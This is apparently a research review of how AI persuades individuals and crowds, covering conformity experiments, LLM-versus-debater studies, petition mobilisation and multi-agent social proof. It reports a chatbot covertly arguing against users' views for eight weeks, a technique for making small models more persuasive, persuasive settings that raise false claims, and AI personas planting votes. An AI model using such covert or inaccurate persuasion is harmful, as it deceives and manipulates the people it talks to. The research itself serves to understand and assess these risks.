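# AI persuasion of crowds and of individuals: social proof, herding and collective goals

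## What makes a crowd different from a set of individuals

Crowd psychology studies how people think and act when they are together and aware of one another. The field began in France in the late nineteenth century, and its oldest question is whether a crowd does anything that its members would not do alone. The question now matters in practice because large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to produce and respond to language, can change people's minds by argument. Most of the evidence for this comes from experiments in which one person talks to one chatbot, but outside the laboratory people often encounter persuasive messages alongside others. They may hear a message in a full hall or read it with other readers' comments underneath, and each person can use the others' reactions to judge it.

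People can form an audience, an interacting group, a live crowd or a network. In an audience, many people receive the same message but learn little about how the others take it, as when commuters hear the same radio bulletin in separate cars. An interacting group is small enough for its members to answer one another, such as a family arguing about where to go on holiday. In a live crowd, such as the spectators at a football match, people react immediately and see and hear each other react. In a network, each person hears from only some of the others and a message travels in steps, as when news of a school closure passes from parent to parent by phone. The boundaries between these forms are loose. Someone who watches the match alone on television belongs to an audience, but if they watched a live stream with a scrolling chat, they would be in something much closer to a live crowd.

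People need more than a shared location to act together. Drury (2025), in *The Psychology of Crowd Behaviour*, separates a physical crowd, which is people in one space, from a psychological crowd, whose members also share a social identity, a sense of being "us". People in a busy railway station are usually only a physical crowd, while a stadium with two sets of supporters contains two psychological crowds. Even a psychological crowd seldom acts in unison. McPhail and Wohlstein (1983), in a review of research on gatherings, reported several scholars' view that behaviour involving every member is extremely rare, and is simple and brief when it occurs. Mostly, small clusters do something together for a while and then separate. So when a speaker is said to have "won over the crowd", nearly always only some of the people present have changed.

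### Direct and social effects

Suppose a charity wants money to repair a flooded school. Of 100 people, 5 would give this month without hearing from the charity. When the charity writes privately to all 100, 20 give. A persuasive effect is the average difference in opinion or behaviour between people exposed to persuasion and a comparison group, so the letter's effect is 15 percentage points. Because nobody sees anybody else's answer, all 15 points are a direct effect, which is the effect of a message on the person who receives it.

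Now the charity reads the same letter aloud to the same 100 people in a hall and asks donors to raise a hand. Suppose 30 hands go up. The social effect is what follows from people reacting to one another, and here it comes to 10 points:

social effect = share who give in public − share who give in private

The two effects add up to the total difference between a public appeal and no appeal, which is 25 points in this case. The social effect isn't always positive. If 20 hands go up, it is zero. If the first rows sit still and the undecided people behind them conclude that nobody thinks much of the charity, perhaps only 12 people give, and the social effect is minus 8. If only 3 give, a letter that worked well in private has done worse in public than no appeal at all. A social effect of zero can also hide changes in who gives, since eight people may give because their neighbours did while eight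 others keep their money because their neighbours seem to be giving enough.

A real experiment would have to divide people at random between the private and the public version, because hearing the appeal once could affect how they respond the second time. A hall also differs from a letter in ways that have nothing to do with the neighbours, such as the speaker's voice and the awkwardness of walking out. A cleaner comparison would keep everyone in the hall and vary only whether they can see each other's raised hands.

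### Two reasons for going along with others

The ten extra donors may have had different reasons. Deutsch and Gerard (1955) supplied the standard terms in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. Under informational influence, a person accepts what others say or do as evidence about reality. Under normative influence, a person conforms to others' expectations, where meeting them feels good and failing to meet them brings alienation. A donor who reasons that thirty people are unlikely to all back a bad charity is responding to information, while one whose employer is sitting two rows behind may be responding to a norm.

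Deutsch and Gerard tested the distinction on 101 students at New York University. In a task devised by Solomon Asch, the students had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. On 24 of 36 judgements, the other participants unanimously gave a plainly wrong answer. Students who sat face to face with three accomplices copied 7.08 of those errors on average. Students who sat behind partitions, and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel, copied 5.92. In a third version, also behind partitions, the experimenters told the students that they formed one of 20 groups, and that members of the five most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. These students copied 12.47 errors on average, about twice as many as those behind partitions without a prize, even though the prize rewarded accuracy. Seven of the 15 students in the prize version mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation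 to the others, while none of the students behind partitions without a prize did.

Deutsch and Gerard attributed the jump to normative influence. They attributed the errors that remained behind the partitions largely to informational influence, because Asch's students had made fewer than one error each when they judged alone. Some normative pressure probably got through the partitions, since many students did not understand that nobody could identify their answers. When students wrote down their own answer before they saw anybody else's, the copying nearly disappeared, and the average fell to 1.67 errors face to face and 1.37 behind the partitions.

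Deutsch and Gerard also considered a case in which the contrary answer came from a measuring or computing machine with a reliable record. They wrote that people might well change their minds, but that the influence would hardly count as normative, since people don't mind disappointing an instrument. This reasoning applies less obviously to an LLM than to a calculator, because an LLM converses, praises and seems to expect things of its user.

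The two kinds of influence should also differ in how long they last. According to *Influencing and Conforming*, a BCcampus textbook chapter, informational influence normally leads to private acceptance, a real change of opinion. Under normative influence, people can say things they do not believe. Afterward, the donor convinced by the thirty hands still has a reason to give again next month, but the donor who gave because his employer was behind him does not.

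### Theories of crowd behaviour

Both kinds of influence depend on a person weighing evidence or approval. The first crowd theorists assumed nearly the opposite. Gustave Le Bon, a French writer, argued in 1895 that people in a crowd lose their conscious personality and come under a kind of collective mind. He thought that numbers make each member feel invincible and anonymity removes any sense of responsibility. Feelings then spread by contagion, which he attributed to an extreme suggestibility similar to hypnosis. One of his examples was the crew of a French frigate. After the watch reported a vessel in distress, officers and sailors saw a raft full of men signalling for help, but the rescue boat found only a few floating branches.

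Le Bon thought that an outside speaker with prestige could move a crowd without arguments, by repeating a bare assertion until it spread by contagion. On this account, a crowd should be easier to persuade than its members individually, and suggestion could make it heroic as readily as criminal. An AI that can repeat one line thousands of times would therefore look formidable, provided that the crowd granted it prestige.

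The contagion theory rests on anecdote. Stott and Drury, in *Contemporary understanding of riots*, treat it as a product of nineteenth-century fears of mass society. Drury counts contagion among the "zombie ideas" that keep circulating after the evidence has refuted them. Reicher, in *The Psychology of Crowd Dynamics*, objects that the early theorists never checked what crowds actually did. He cites E. P. Thompson, who did check, by examining several hundred English food riots from around the turn of the nineteenth century. The riots generally began when merchants were moving grain to a distant market. The rioters seized the grain, sold it at a popular price and gave the merchants the money, sometimes along with the sacks, which contagion does not explain.

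The American psychologist Floyd Allport had already attacked the idea of a collective mind in 1924. Reicher's *The determination of collective behaviour* (1984) explains that Allport thought a crowd accentuates individuality, because people act together on the inclinations each already had, but with more force. On this view, a speaker can prompt a crowd to act but cannot give it a new direction. The charity would learn most of what it needed by asking the 100 people about their sympathies beforehand, and an AI with a good profile of each person would have little more to learn about the crowd.

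The food riots are also hard to explain with Allport's theory. Hunger was surely the inclination the rioters shared, yet Thompson noted that starving people often stay passive, and those who did riot kept to common ideas about where grain should go and at what price. Individual drives may explain a crowd's energy but not the rules it follows. Allport partly conceded this in 1962, when he wrote that discarding the idea of a crowd mind still left the difference in crowd behaviour to describe.

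In the emergent-norm theory of the American sociologists Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian, a crowd forms around a confusing event for which ordinary conventions give no guidance. People look around, talk, and work out together what is now appropriate, without any plan. OpenStax's *Collective Behavior*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with Hurricane Katrina, where people who took supplies from shops saw themselves as surviving, while some outsiders saw looting. Timing should matter a great deal to an outside speaker. Someone who confidently explains what is happening in the first minutes may help set the norm, but an hour later the same explanation will face a norm that already exists.

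A Halloween study described by PsyPost, a psychology news site, fits this theory on a small scale. Groups of children came to a table with sweets and money on it, and most of the others followed the first child's example, whether that child took more than the permitted share or was honest. Drury points out that the theory does not explain why some first acts become norms and others do not, or how a new norm can spread through a large crowd so quickly.

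The Halloween study also found that the first child stole more often when anonymous or in a group. Psychologists called this deindividuation, a state in which people lose the sense of being identifiable individuals and become less inhibited. The idea is a laboratory version of Le Bon's loss of self, and according to Drury it was the dominant model in psychology until the late 1990s. Postmes and Spears (1998), in *Deindividuation and antinormative behavior*, pooled the experiments, 60 of them by PsyPost's count. They found that people conformed more to the norms of the immediate situation, whereas the theory predicted that anonymity and immersion in a group would make them break social norms. Spears (2021), in *Social Influence and Group Identity*, explains that whether people are breaking norms depends on which norms are meant, since a group that breaks society's general rules may be closely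 following its own local ones.

Postmes and Spears were not neutral, since they favoured a rival theory, and most of their 60 studies took place offline. Postmes, Spears and colleagues (2001) later extended the result in *Social Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication*. They primed some online groups to value efficiency and others to value helpfulness, and only the anonymous groups behaved accordingly.

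The rival theory is the social identity account, which Reicher based largely on a 1980 riot in St Pauls, a district of Bristol. He argued that people in a crowd keep a sense of self, but it shifts from "I" to "we", and they act on what "we" stand for. The Open University's *Social identities and the dynamics of crowds* reports that participants described themselves as members of a poor community oppressed by the police and exploited by financial institutions. Their targets were the police, financial institutions and symbols of luxury. Drury relates that when somebody first threw stones at the police, others quickly joined in, but when somebody threw a stone at a bus, people in the crowd criticised it and nobody followed. Turner and Killian's theory did not explain why some first acts spread and others do not. On Reicher's account, an act spreads if it fits who the crowd's members think they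 are.

Reicher's experiments point the same way, which makes it less likely that the riot was a special case. People who were anonymous within a group conformed more to its norms, while those who were anonymous in isolation conformed less. Deutsch and Gerard's figures show something similar. Partitions reduced copying among strangers with nothing in common, but the students who copied most were just as hidden and believed they belonged to a team. Spears would add that Deutsch and Gerard's two categories, social pressure and evidence, leave something out. People often trust a view because their own group holds it, and they may come to accept it privately, so the two categories are not always separate.

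An outside speaker's first hurdle is being seen as an outsider. Spears cites a meta-analysis of 20 studies by Barreto and Hogg, which found that leaders who are more typical of a group have more influence in it. He also describes work by David and Turner in which moderate feminists moved towards the position of radical feminists when the researchers presented the radicals as part of the same movement, but not when they presented them as a separate camp. Even apparently automatic mimicry tends to stop or reverse when the other person belongs to an opposed group. A negative social effect can arise this way, because members of a crowd who watch each other reject an outsider learn that rejecting the outsider is their group's norm.

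A speaker may also influence which group people think of as "we". In another experiment that Spears reviews, Lea and colleagues put two British and two Dutch people, two men and two women, into online discussions. The four split by nationality when the topic was British food and by sex when it was sport on television. Outsiders can also unite a crowd against them. Drury describes how police can do this, even among people who had little in common beforehand, by treating a mixed crowd indiscriminately and in a way that its members think illegitimate.

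The speakers in all this research were human, so applying it to AI is inference. The social identity account would expect an AI that identifies itself as one to have little of an insider's influence, because it is not a fellow townsman or supporter. It might still influence a crowd by informing it. Spears remarks that a person alone in a forest who sees a rabbit bolt may sensibly run too, because for the purpose at hand the two share a predator, and a crowd could treat an AI's answer on a technical matter in much the same way. If an AI passes for a member of an anonymous online group, the others have little besides its words to judge it by. If those words sound like the group's own, the theory gives no reason why its influence should be weaker than a person's.

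## How well AI persuades one person at a time

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure a direct effect, like that of the charity's private letter. We need to know how much an AI can persuade one person who talks to it alone before we can claim that a crowd changes the result.

### The standard experiment

Participants first rate a political statement, for example that the minimum wage should rise, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100. The researchers then randomly assign some of them to exchange written messages with an AI instructed to change their minds, and the rest to chat with an AI about something neutral. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers compare the two groups' final ratings, usually after adjusting statistically for each person's first rating.

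The neutral chat shows how much ratings change without persuasion, since people may answer a question differently after a few minutes to think about it. If average agreement rises from 50 to 64 after the persuasive conversations and from 50 to 51 after the neutral ones, the effect is 13 points. This is an average shift along the scale, so it doesn't mean that 13 people in 100 changed sides.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

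*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this design to compare AI with people who persuade competitively or professionally. Its four experiments took place between October 2025 and May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three experiments covered ten British policy questions, and the fourth covered donations to charity. The AIs were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Participants did not know whether a person or a machine was writing to them, and a typical policy conversation took 14 minutes.

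The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points. Every human group did worse, as the results from Hackenburg and colleagues show:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | A four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues, seven days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
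| 56 elite debaters | Their own choice of issues and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They had good reason to try hard, since the best performer won £1,000 and each conversation earned a bonus that depended on how the debater compared with the AI. Among participants who began on the opposite side, 48% of those who talked with the AI ended up agreeing with it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with the human groups.

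An average could hide a few very persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each of the 275 people who acted as persuaders in the first two experiments. The best of them, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. Coached debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, they wrote longer messages with about 50% more checkable claims, but their gain of 1 point was too small to distinguish from chance.

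The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it reply at about the length and pace of a person. Before coaching, the debaters had written 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds over it, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In one set of conversations, the researchers held the AI to about 55 words per reply, after a delay of about 92 seconds. Its lead fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, give or take 1.7.

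### Information throughput

Hackenburg and colleagues trace the AI's lead to information throughput, the amount of content a persuader can deliver in a given time. The content that matters seems to be checkable factual claims. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Participants rated the slowed AI lower mostly on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell roughly half as far. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

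That is a strong pattern, but it doesn't show that the number of claims is the cause, because the restriction cut length, speed and claims all at once. It is also unclear why more claims would help. Each claim might persuade a little, or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument a given person finds convincing. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them.

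*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two American experiments with 19,145 participants, in which relying on information did not always make chatbots more persuasive. In the second experiment, instructions to rely on information made Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. Conversations that relied on explicit sources and numbers shifted opinion no further than others, while those that urged a concrete action shifted it most. The results are weaker evidence against the effect of the amount of text, because most participants received a lot of it. The chatbots wrote a median of 757 words, compared with 68 for participants.

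### What makes a model more persuasive, and less accurate

The number of claims had already stood out in a larger project. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to 19 LLMs about 707 political issues, and varied factors that a developer or campaigner could change.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. Instructions mattered more. A model told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling a model to use storytelling or appeal to the participant's moral values worked less well than asking it for facts.

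The largest gains came from post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned to predict text. Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also developed a method in which the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn, a second model predicted how persuasive each would be, and the participant saw only the top-rated reply. This added 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models. It raised a small model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model of the time. An actor with modest resources could therefore build a capable persuader without a leading laboratory's cooperation.

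Personalisation did surprisingly little to make the models more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also age, gender and political leanings. This increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average, and by no more than 1 point in any version.

The same changes that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims, mostly by automated means, and rated 81% of them more accurate than not. When they told the newer version of GPT-4o to use information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

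The false claims were probably a by-product of the volume of claims, not the reason for the success. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but became no more persuasive. People did not seem to notice the errors either. In the debater experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied. This is a worry for people who audit AI as well as for voters.

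Most of the effect fades within months. One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 project retained 36% to 42% of the original shift. In the later experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effects again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

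### Changing minds and prompting action

Campaigns and charities usually want people to act, and a change of opinion may not be enough. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured action directly in two experiments with 14,779 British adults (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). An AI tried to persuade each participant to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, the treatment of pigs or child poverty. A signature counted only if the participant opened the petition page, entered a name and email address and submitted the form.

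Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversations raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second, or about 20 extra signatures per 100 participants. In the first experiment, participants also gave an average of 8 pence more of their bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition.

How much a method changed people's opinions did not reliably predict how many signatures it produced. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the correlation between each method's effect on opinion and its effect on signing, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, neither distinguishable from zero. In the second experiment, facts about the issue were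 among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures, although they still added 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and a free choice among all the strategies added 23.7.

With only eight strategies to compare, all fairly close together on signing, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate correlation between opinion change and signing. It also compares strategies rather than individuals, so it doesn't show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. Even so, a ranking of persuasion techniques by their effect on opinion is a poor guide to which will get people to act.

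Hackenburg and colleagues also found that opinions shifted mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. They liken this to the distinction in politics between persuasion, which wins over the unconvinced, and mobilisation, which gets sympathisers to act. They checked whether supporters' opinions shifted less because they had less room to move up the agreement scale, and concluded that this did not explain the difference.

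The donation experiment shows that AI can beat professionals at prompting action too. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation still had a detectable effect on giving. Giving up part of a £1 bonus is also a small sacrifice compared with the sums some fans give during live streams.

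### Campaign advertising and the cost per voter

A campaign would compare a chatbot with what it already buys, mostly advertising. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, made this comparison with 10,417 participants and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet persuaded people about as well as videos of human advocates. In their first experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 points immediately and by about 5 points five weeks later. In the 2026 study, Chen and colleagues found that newer models did better than a video of under a minute on the same question, with a gain of 20.3 points compared with 13.5.

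Outside an experiment, a campaign must first get people to watch or talk. The 2025 study took account of this with a simple calculation:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person ÷ effect on each person reached

When Chen and colleagues advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms, each conversation cost $3.68. If the lasting effect is 5 percentage points, one conversation in 20 produces a supporter, at a cost of $74 per voter. Recruiting people through Prolific, a site that pays them to take part in research, lowered the cost per voter to $48. A YouTube advertisement cost about 5 cents per view, but the researchers assumed that its effect in ordinary life would be only 1% of its effect in the experiment, or 0.05 points, which gives $100 per voter.

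The chatbot's apparent advantage depends almost entirely on the assumption that only 1% of the video's effect would survive outside the experiment. Chen and colleagues chose the lowest estimate from 12 experts, and did not discount the chatbot's effect at all. The median estimate was 14%, which would reduce the cost of the advertisements to about $7 per voter, far below the chatbot's. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions treat the two methods differently, and the figures don't establish that chatbots are the cheaper way to win votes.

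Reaching many people is harder still. Of 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering $1 for a chat, 73 wrote at least two messages. Participants in the experiments had already agreed to take part for money, and most stayed for several minutes of political argument, so the large effects apply to people who are paid to engage.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They paid 3,160 American voters to use a general-purpose chatbot regularly, but mostly let them choose the topics. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. On a proposal to pay $1,500 a month, this moved about 1 person in 100 to the chatbot's side, a shift too small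 to distinguish from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved 21 in 100.

The hidden campaign failed partly because 40% of its targets never saw a message about basic income. Those who did see one still changed their views far less than people in the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument. Velez and colleagues also found that users rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

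Tappin's essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) makes the general point that a message's effect on a population depends on how many people it reaches as well as on how much it moves each of them. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) argues that the persuasive power measured in experiments has so far not appeared outside them. But American campaigns have begun to experiment with AI that exchanges text messages with voters, sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (October 2026).

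### What could carry over to a crowd

None of these experiments put an AI in front of an audience, so we can only infer how their results apply to crowds. The most obvious difference would be that an AI giving one speech to many people couldn't answer each listener's objections. In the 2025 project, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word written message moved opinion by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Conversation added 2.9 and 3.6 points respectively, which suggests that a one-way message has about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation.

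A speech might persuade better than a short written message because it can hold far more. In the debater experiments, the AI wrote roughly 1,900 words in an average conversation, which would take about 13 minutes to read aloud. If a long list of arguments works by including something for everyone, it could suit a mixed audience well. The gains from personalisation were small, so a speaker who cannot tailor the message to each listener's age or politics would lose little.

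The AI's lead over human experts is less likely to hold on a stage. It came from writing faster than anyone can type, and Hackenburg and colleagues had disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters could not use prepared text. A speaker on stage can bring a script full of facts and talk as fast as a synthetic voice. The AI would regain its advantage if it also held a separate conversation with each audience member at the same time, which no human speaker can do.

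An AI speaker seems more likely to mobilise a crowd than to persuade it. People who turn up to a rally or follow a particular broadcaster mostly sympathise already, and sympathisers supplied most of the extra signatures in the petition experiments. They have also chosen to listen, which removes much of the difficulty Velez and colleagues faced. An AI could therefore change few opinions in such a crowd and still prompt many people to act. Some techniques would have to change, because a speaker who cannot hear each listener's replies cannot lead them from a small promise to a larger one. Members of a crowd would also see how many people around them were signing, whereas participants in the experiments signed alone.

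## How visible agreement changes minds, and what happens when AI supplies it

A person at a rally sees forty people queuing to sign a petition that she hasn't read. If she joins them, she is probably relying on social proof, which means taking what other people do or say as a guide to what is right or worth doing. She may infer that forty people are unlikely to all sign something foolish, which is informational influence, or that people here expect one another to sign, which is normative influence.

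The queue is evidence of the petition's quality only if the forty people in it made up their own minds. If she learns that an organiser paid them to stand there, the queue no longer gives her a reason to think well of the petition, though she may still feel awkward walking past. The same problem arises when the apparent majority consists of AI agents, which are LLMs set up to take part in a conversation or act over several steps.

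### One person against a unanimous group

Deutsch and Gerard borrowed their line-matching task from the best-known experiments on visible agreement. As Asch (1955) describes in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, seven to nine male students sat in a room and called out their answers in turn. All but one were working for Asch and gave the same wrong answer on 12 of 18 rounds. The 123 students he tested went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although people who judge such lines alone err less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the students never went along, while some did so nearly every time.

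Larger majorities led students to give more wrong answers, but adding opponents beyond three had little further effect. Students answered wrongly on 3.6% of rounds against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. With four to fifteen opponents, the rate stayed between 31% and about 37%.

A break in the majority's unanimity had a larger effect. When one other person in the room gave correct answers, errors fell to a quarter of their usual level. Errors also fell, to 9%, in groups where Asch had the dissenter choose a line further from the truth than the majority's choice. When an ally answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority, students began to give in about as often as those who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the ally instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean.

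Asch found both kinds of influence when he interviewed the students. Some had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the majority was right, while others had not wanted to spoil his results. Many of those who gave in did so even though they suspected that the majority were "sheep" following the first person to answer, or victims of an optical illusion. Evidently, people who doubt that a majority has thought for itself may still follow it.

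Later researchers found the same effect, often somewhat weaker. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, cite a 1996 meta-analysis by Bond and Smith that found an average error rate of 25% across 44 close replications. In their own experiment, with students in Bern and five accomplices in each group, the rate was 33%. When they paid students one Swiss franc for each correct answer, it dropped to 25%. Deutsch and Gerard's theatre tickets had increased errors, probably because that prize depended on the whole group's accuracy, while Franzen and Mader paid each student for their own.

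Franzen and Mader also asked five political questions, which have no correct answer. 72% of the students said that Swiss trade unions should have more power when the accomplices said so, compared with 29% when the accomplices said the opposite. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions. It is hard to know how much of this was real persuasion, because the students answered aloud in front of the group and may have given the issues little thought. Comparing people's public and private answers can help show this, and *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* recommends collecting both from the same person.

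Conformity also depends on who is in the majority. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes a 2019 replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina, in which students conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. This fits the social identity account and is a reason to expect less conformity when the majority are machines.

### Street crowds and website votes

Unlike Asch's students, who had to answer, passers-by in the street can ignore everyone. In 1969 the psychologist Stanley Milgram, with Leonard Bickman and Lawrence Berkowitz, had groups of 1 to 15 people stop on a busy New York pavement and stare up at a window. When one person stared, 42% of passers-by looked up and 4% stopped. When 15 people stared, 86% looked up and 40% stopped. Stopping takes more time than glancing up, so it makes sense that few people stopped for a single starer. But crowd size also had a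 much larger effect on stopping, as the share of people who stopped rose tenfold while the share who looked up only doubled.

More recent measurements suggest that this kind of copying is weaker than Milgram's figures imply. In *Visual attention and the acquisition of information in human crowds*, Gallup, Hale and colleagues tracked the movements and head direction of 3,325 pedestrians, and in one of their two studies planted a group that gazed up at a building. National Geographic's *What are you looking at?* reports that people tended to look where others were looking, but much less than popular psychology books suggest, and that there was no tipping point at which a group suddenly became irresistible. Pedestrians mostly responded to others within about two metres, so a large crowd doesn't necessarily influence everyone who can see it.

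On a website, visible agreement can be just a number beside a comment. Comments with high scores attract further votes, but as MIT News explains, this alone does not show social influence, because those comments may simply be good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias* (2013), separated influence from quality by assigning artificial votes at random to 101,281 comments over five months on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. Some comments received one artificial up-vote when they appeared, some received one artificial down-vote, and the rest received no artificial vote.

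A planted up-vote made the first reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up. This is a relative increase, not 32 more up-votes per 100 readers. Taylor (2013), in his own summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, adds that the up-vote raised final scores by 25%. Planted down-votes had no lasting effect on average, because some readers copied them while others voted the comment up to correct them. Few readers voted. UPI (2013) reports 308,515 ratings from more than 10 million views, or fewer than one rating for every 30 views.

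A planted vote could raise scores by attracting more generous voters or by making the usual voters more generous. Taylor found little evidence that it attracted a different kind of person. But the share of up-votes changed within the same subgroups of readers, so at least part of the effect came from people judging the comment differently, even though they had read no additional arguments. Anyone with a spare account could plant such a vote, and someone running a network of AI personas could plant thousands.

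### The same arguments from one, three or five AI agents

In all these experiments, people believed the majority was human. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested people who knew they were talking to AI agents. The 93 participants (some of the paper's statistics imply 94) discussed whether self-driving cars should be allowed on the roads and whether violent video games promote violence among young people. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to talk with one, three or five agents. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other, and participants rated their opinions on a 6-point scale before and after.

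Every version used the same scripted arguments, made either by one agent or by several taking turns. If each agent had brought its own arguments, participants facing three or five agents would also have heard more arguments, and the experiments with single chatbots suggest that making more claims is more persuasive. A larger shift could then have come from the extra arguments rather than the number of speakers.

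When the agents disagreed with the participant, people who talked to one agent moved an average of 0.161 points away from its position, while people who talked to three moved an average of 0.509 points towards theirs. Five agents did not shift opinions further than three, and the shift with five was not reliably larger than with one. The number of agents made no detectable difference to how far people moved on one of the two topics, or when the agents already agreed with the participant. However, people who talked to five agreeing agents ended up with more extreme opinions than those who talked to three.

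Participants also rated how much they had felt influenced, on a 7-point scale. Normative influence, such as feeling they had to agree, rose from 2.9 with one disagreeing agent to 3.8 with three. One participant compared the five agents to a high-school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". Informational influence did not rise, and the share of participants who found a disagreeing agent's arguments convincing stayed at around a third, whatever the number of agents.

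Deutsch and Gerard had expected a reliable machine to influence people by informing them and hardly at all by social pressure. Song's participants reported nearly the opposite. But people are not always good at explaining why they changed their minds. These participants also gave their final opinions in a questionnaire, where they had no need to please the agents, so the change may have been more than outward compliance.

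With only about 30 people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The gap between one and three disagreeing agents was 0.67 points, but given the spread of the answers, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. Song and colleagues also tested for opinion change in four overlapping comparisons, covering agreement and disagreement on each of the two topics. Two of the four were statistically significant at the usual threshold, and neither would remain so after a strict correction for running four tests. The rise in felt pressure is more convincing because it appeared in all four comparisons.

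It is harder to explain why five agents brought no further gain. Song and colleagues suggest reactance, a tendency to resist when one feels pushed, but they did not measure it. It could also be chance, or the levelling off that Asch saw after three opponents. People in the five-agent group were also about seven years younger on average than the others, and in some analyses, younger participants reported more pressure. Age may therefore explain some of the pressure that group reported, but it would not explain why their opinions moved so little.

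Besides dividing up a script, the agents in the groups praised each other's points, and a host agent remarked on their agreement, which made two participants feel like outsiders. The experiment therefore compares a single agent with a group that displays its unity. Agents that agreed without drawing attention to it might have less effect. The scripted arguments were also weak, since a single agent using them did not change opinions on average. Nobody knows whether extra voices would add as much to the far more persuasive arguments that current models write themselves.

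Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, found more sign of informational influence. They had 127 people discuss a factual claim and a question of values with three agents in a group chat. In one version, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one opposed the participant and two gave support. In a third, the two supporters changed sides one after the other. On factual claims, opinions changed fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed the participant. On questions of values, the changes were smaller and less consistent. This difference suggests that people treated the agreement partly as evidence. However, the clearest differences were in how much opinions changed, regardless of direction. Three opposing agents also presumably raised more objections than one.

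### An AI companion that gives in or holds out

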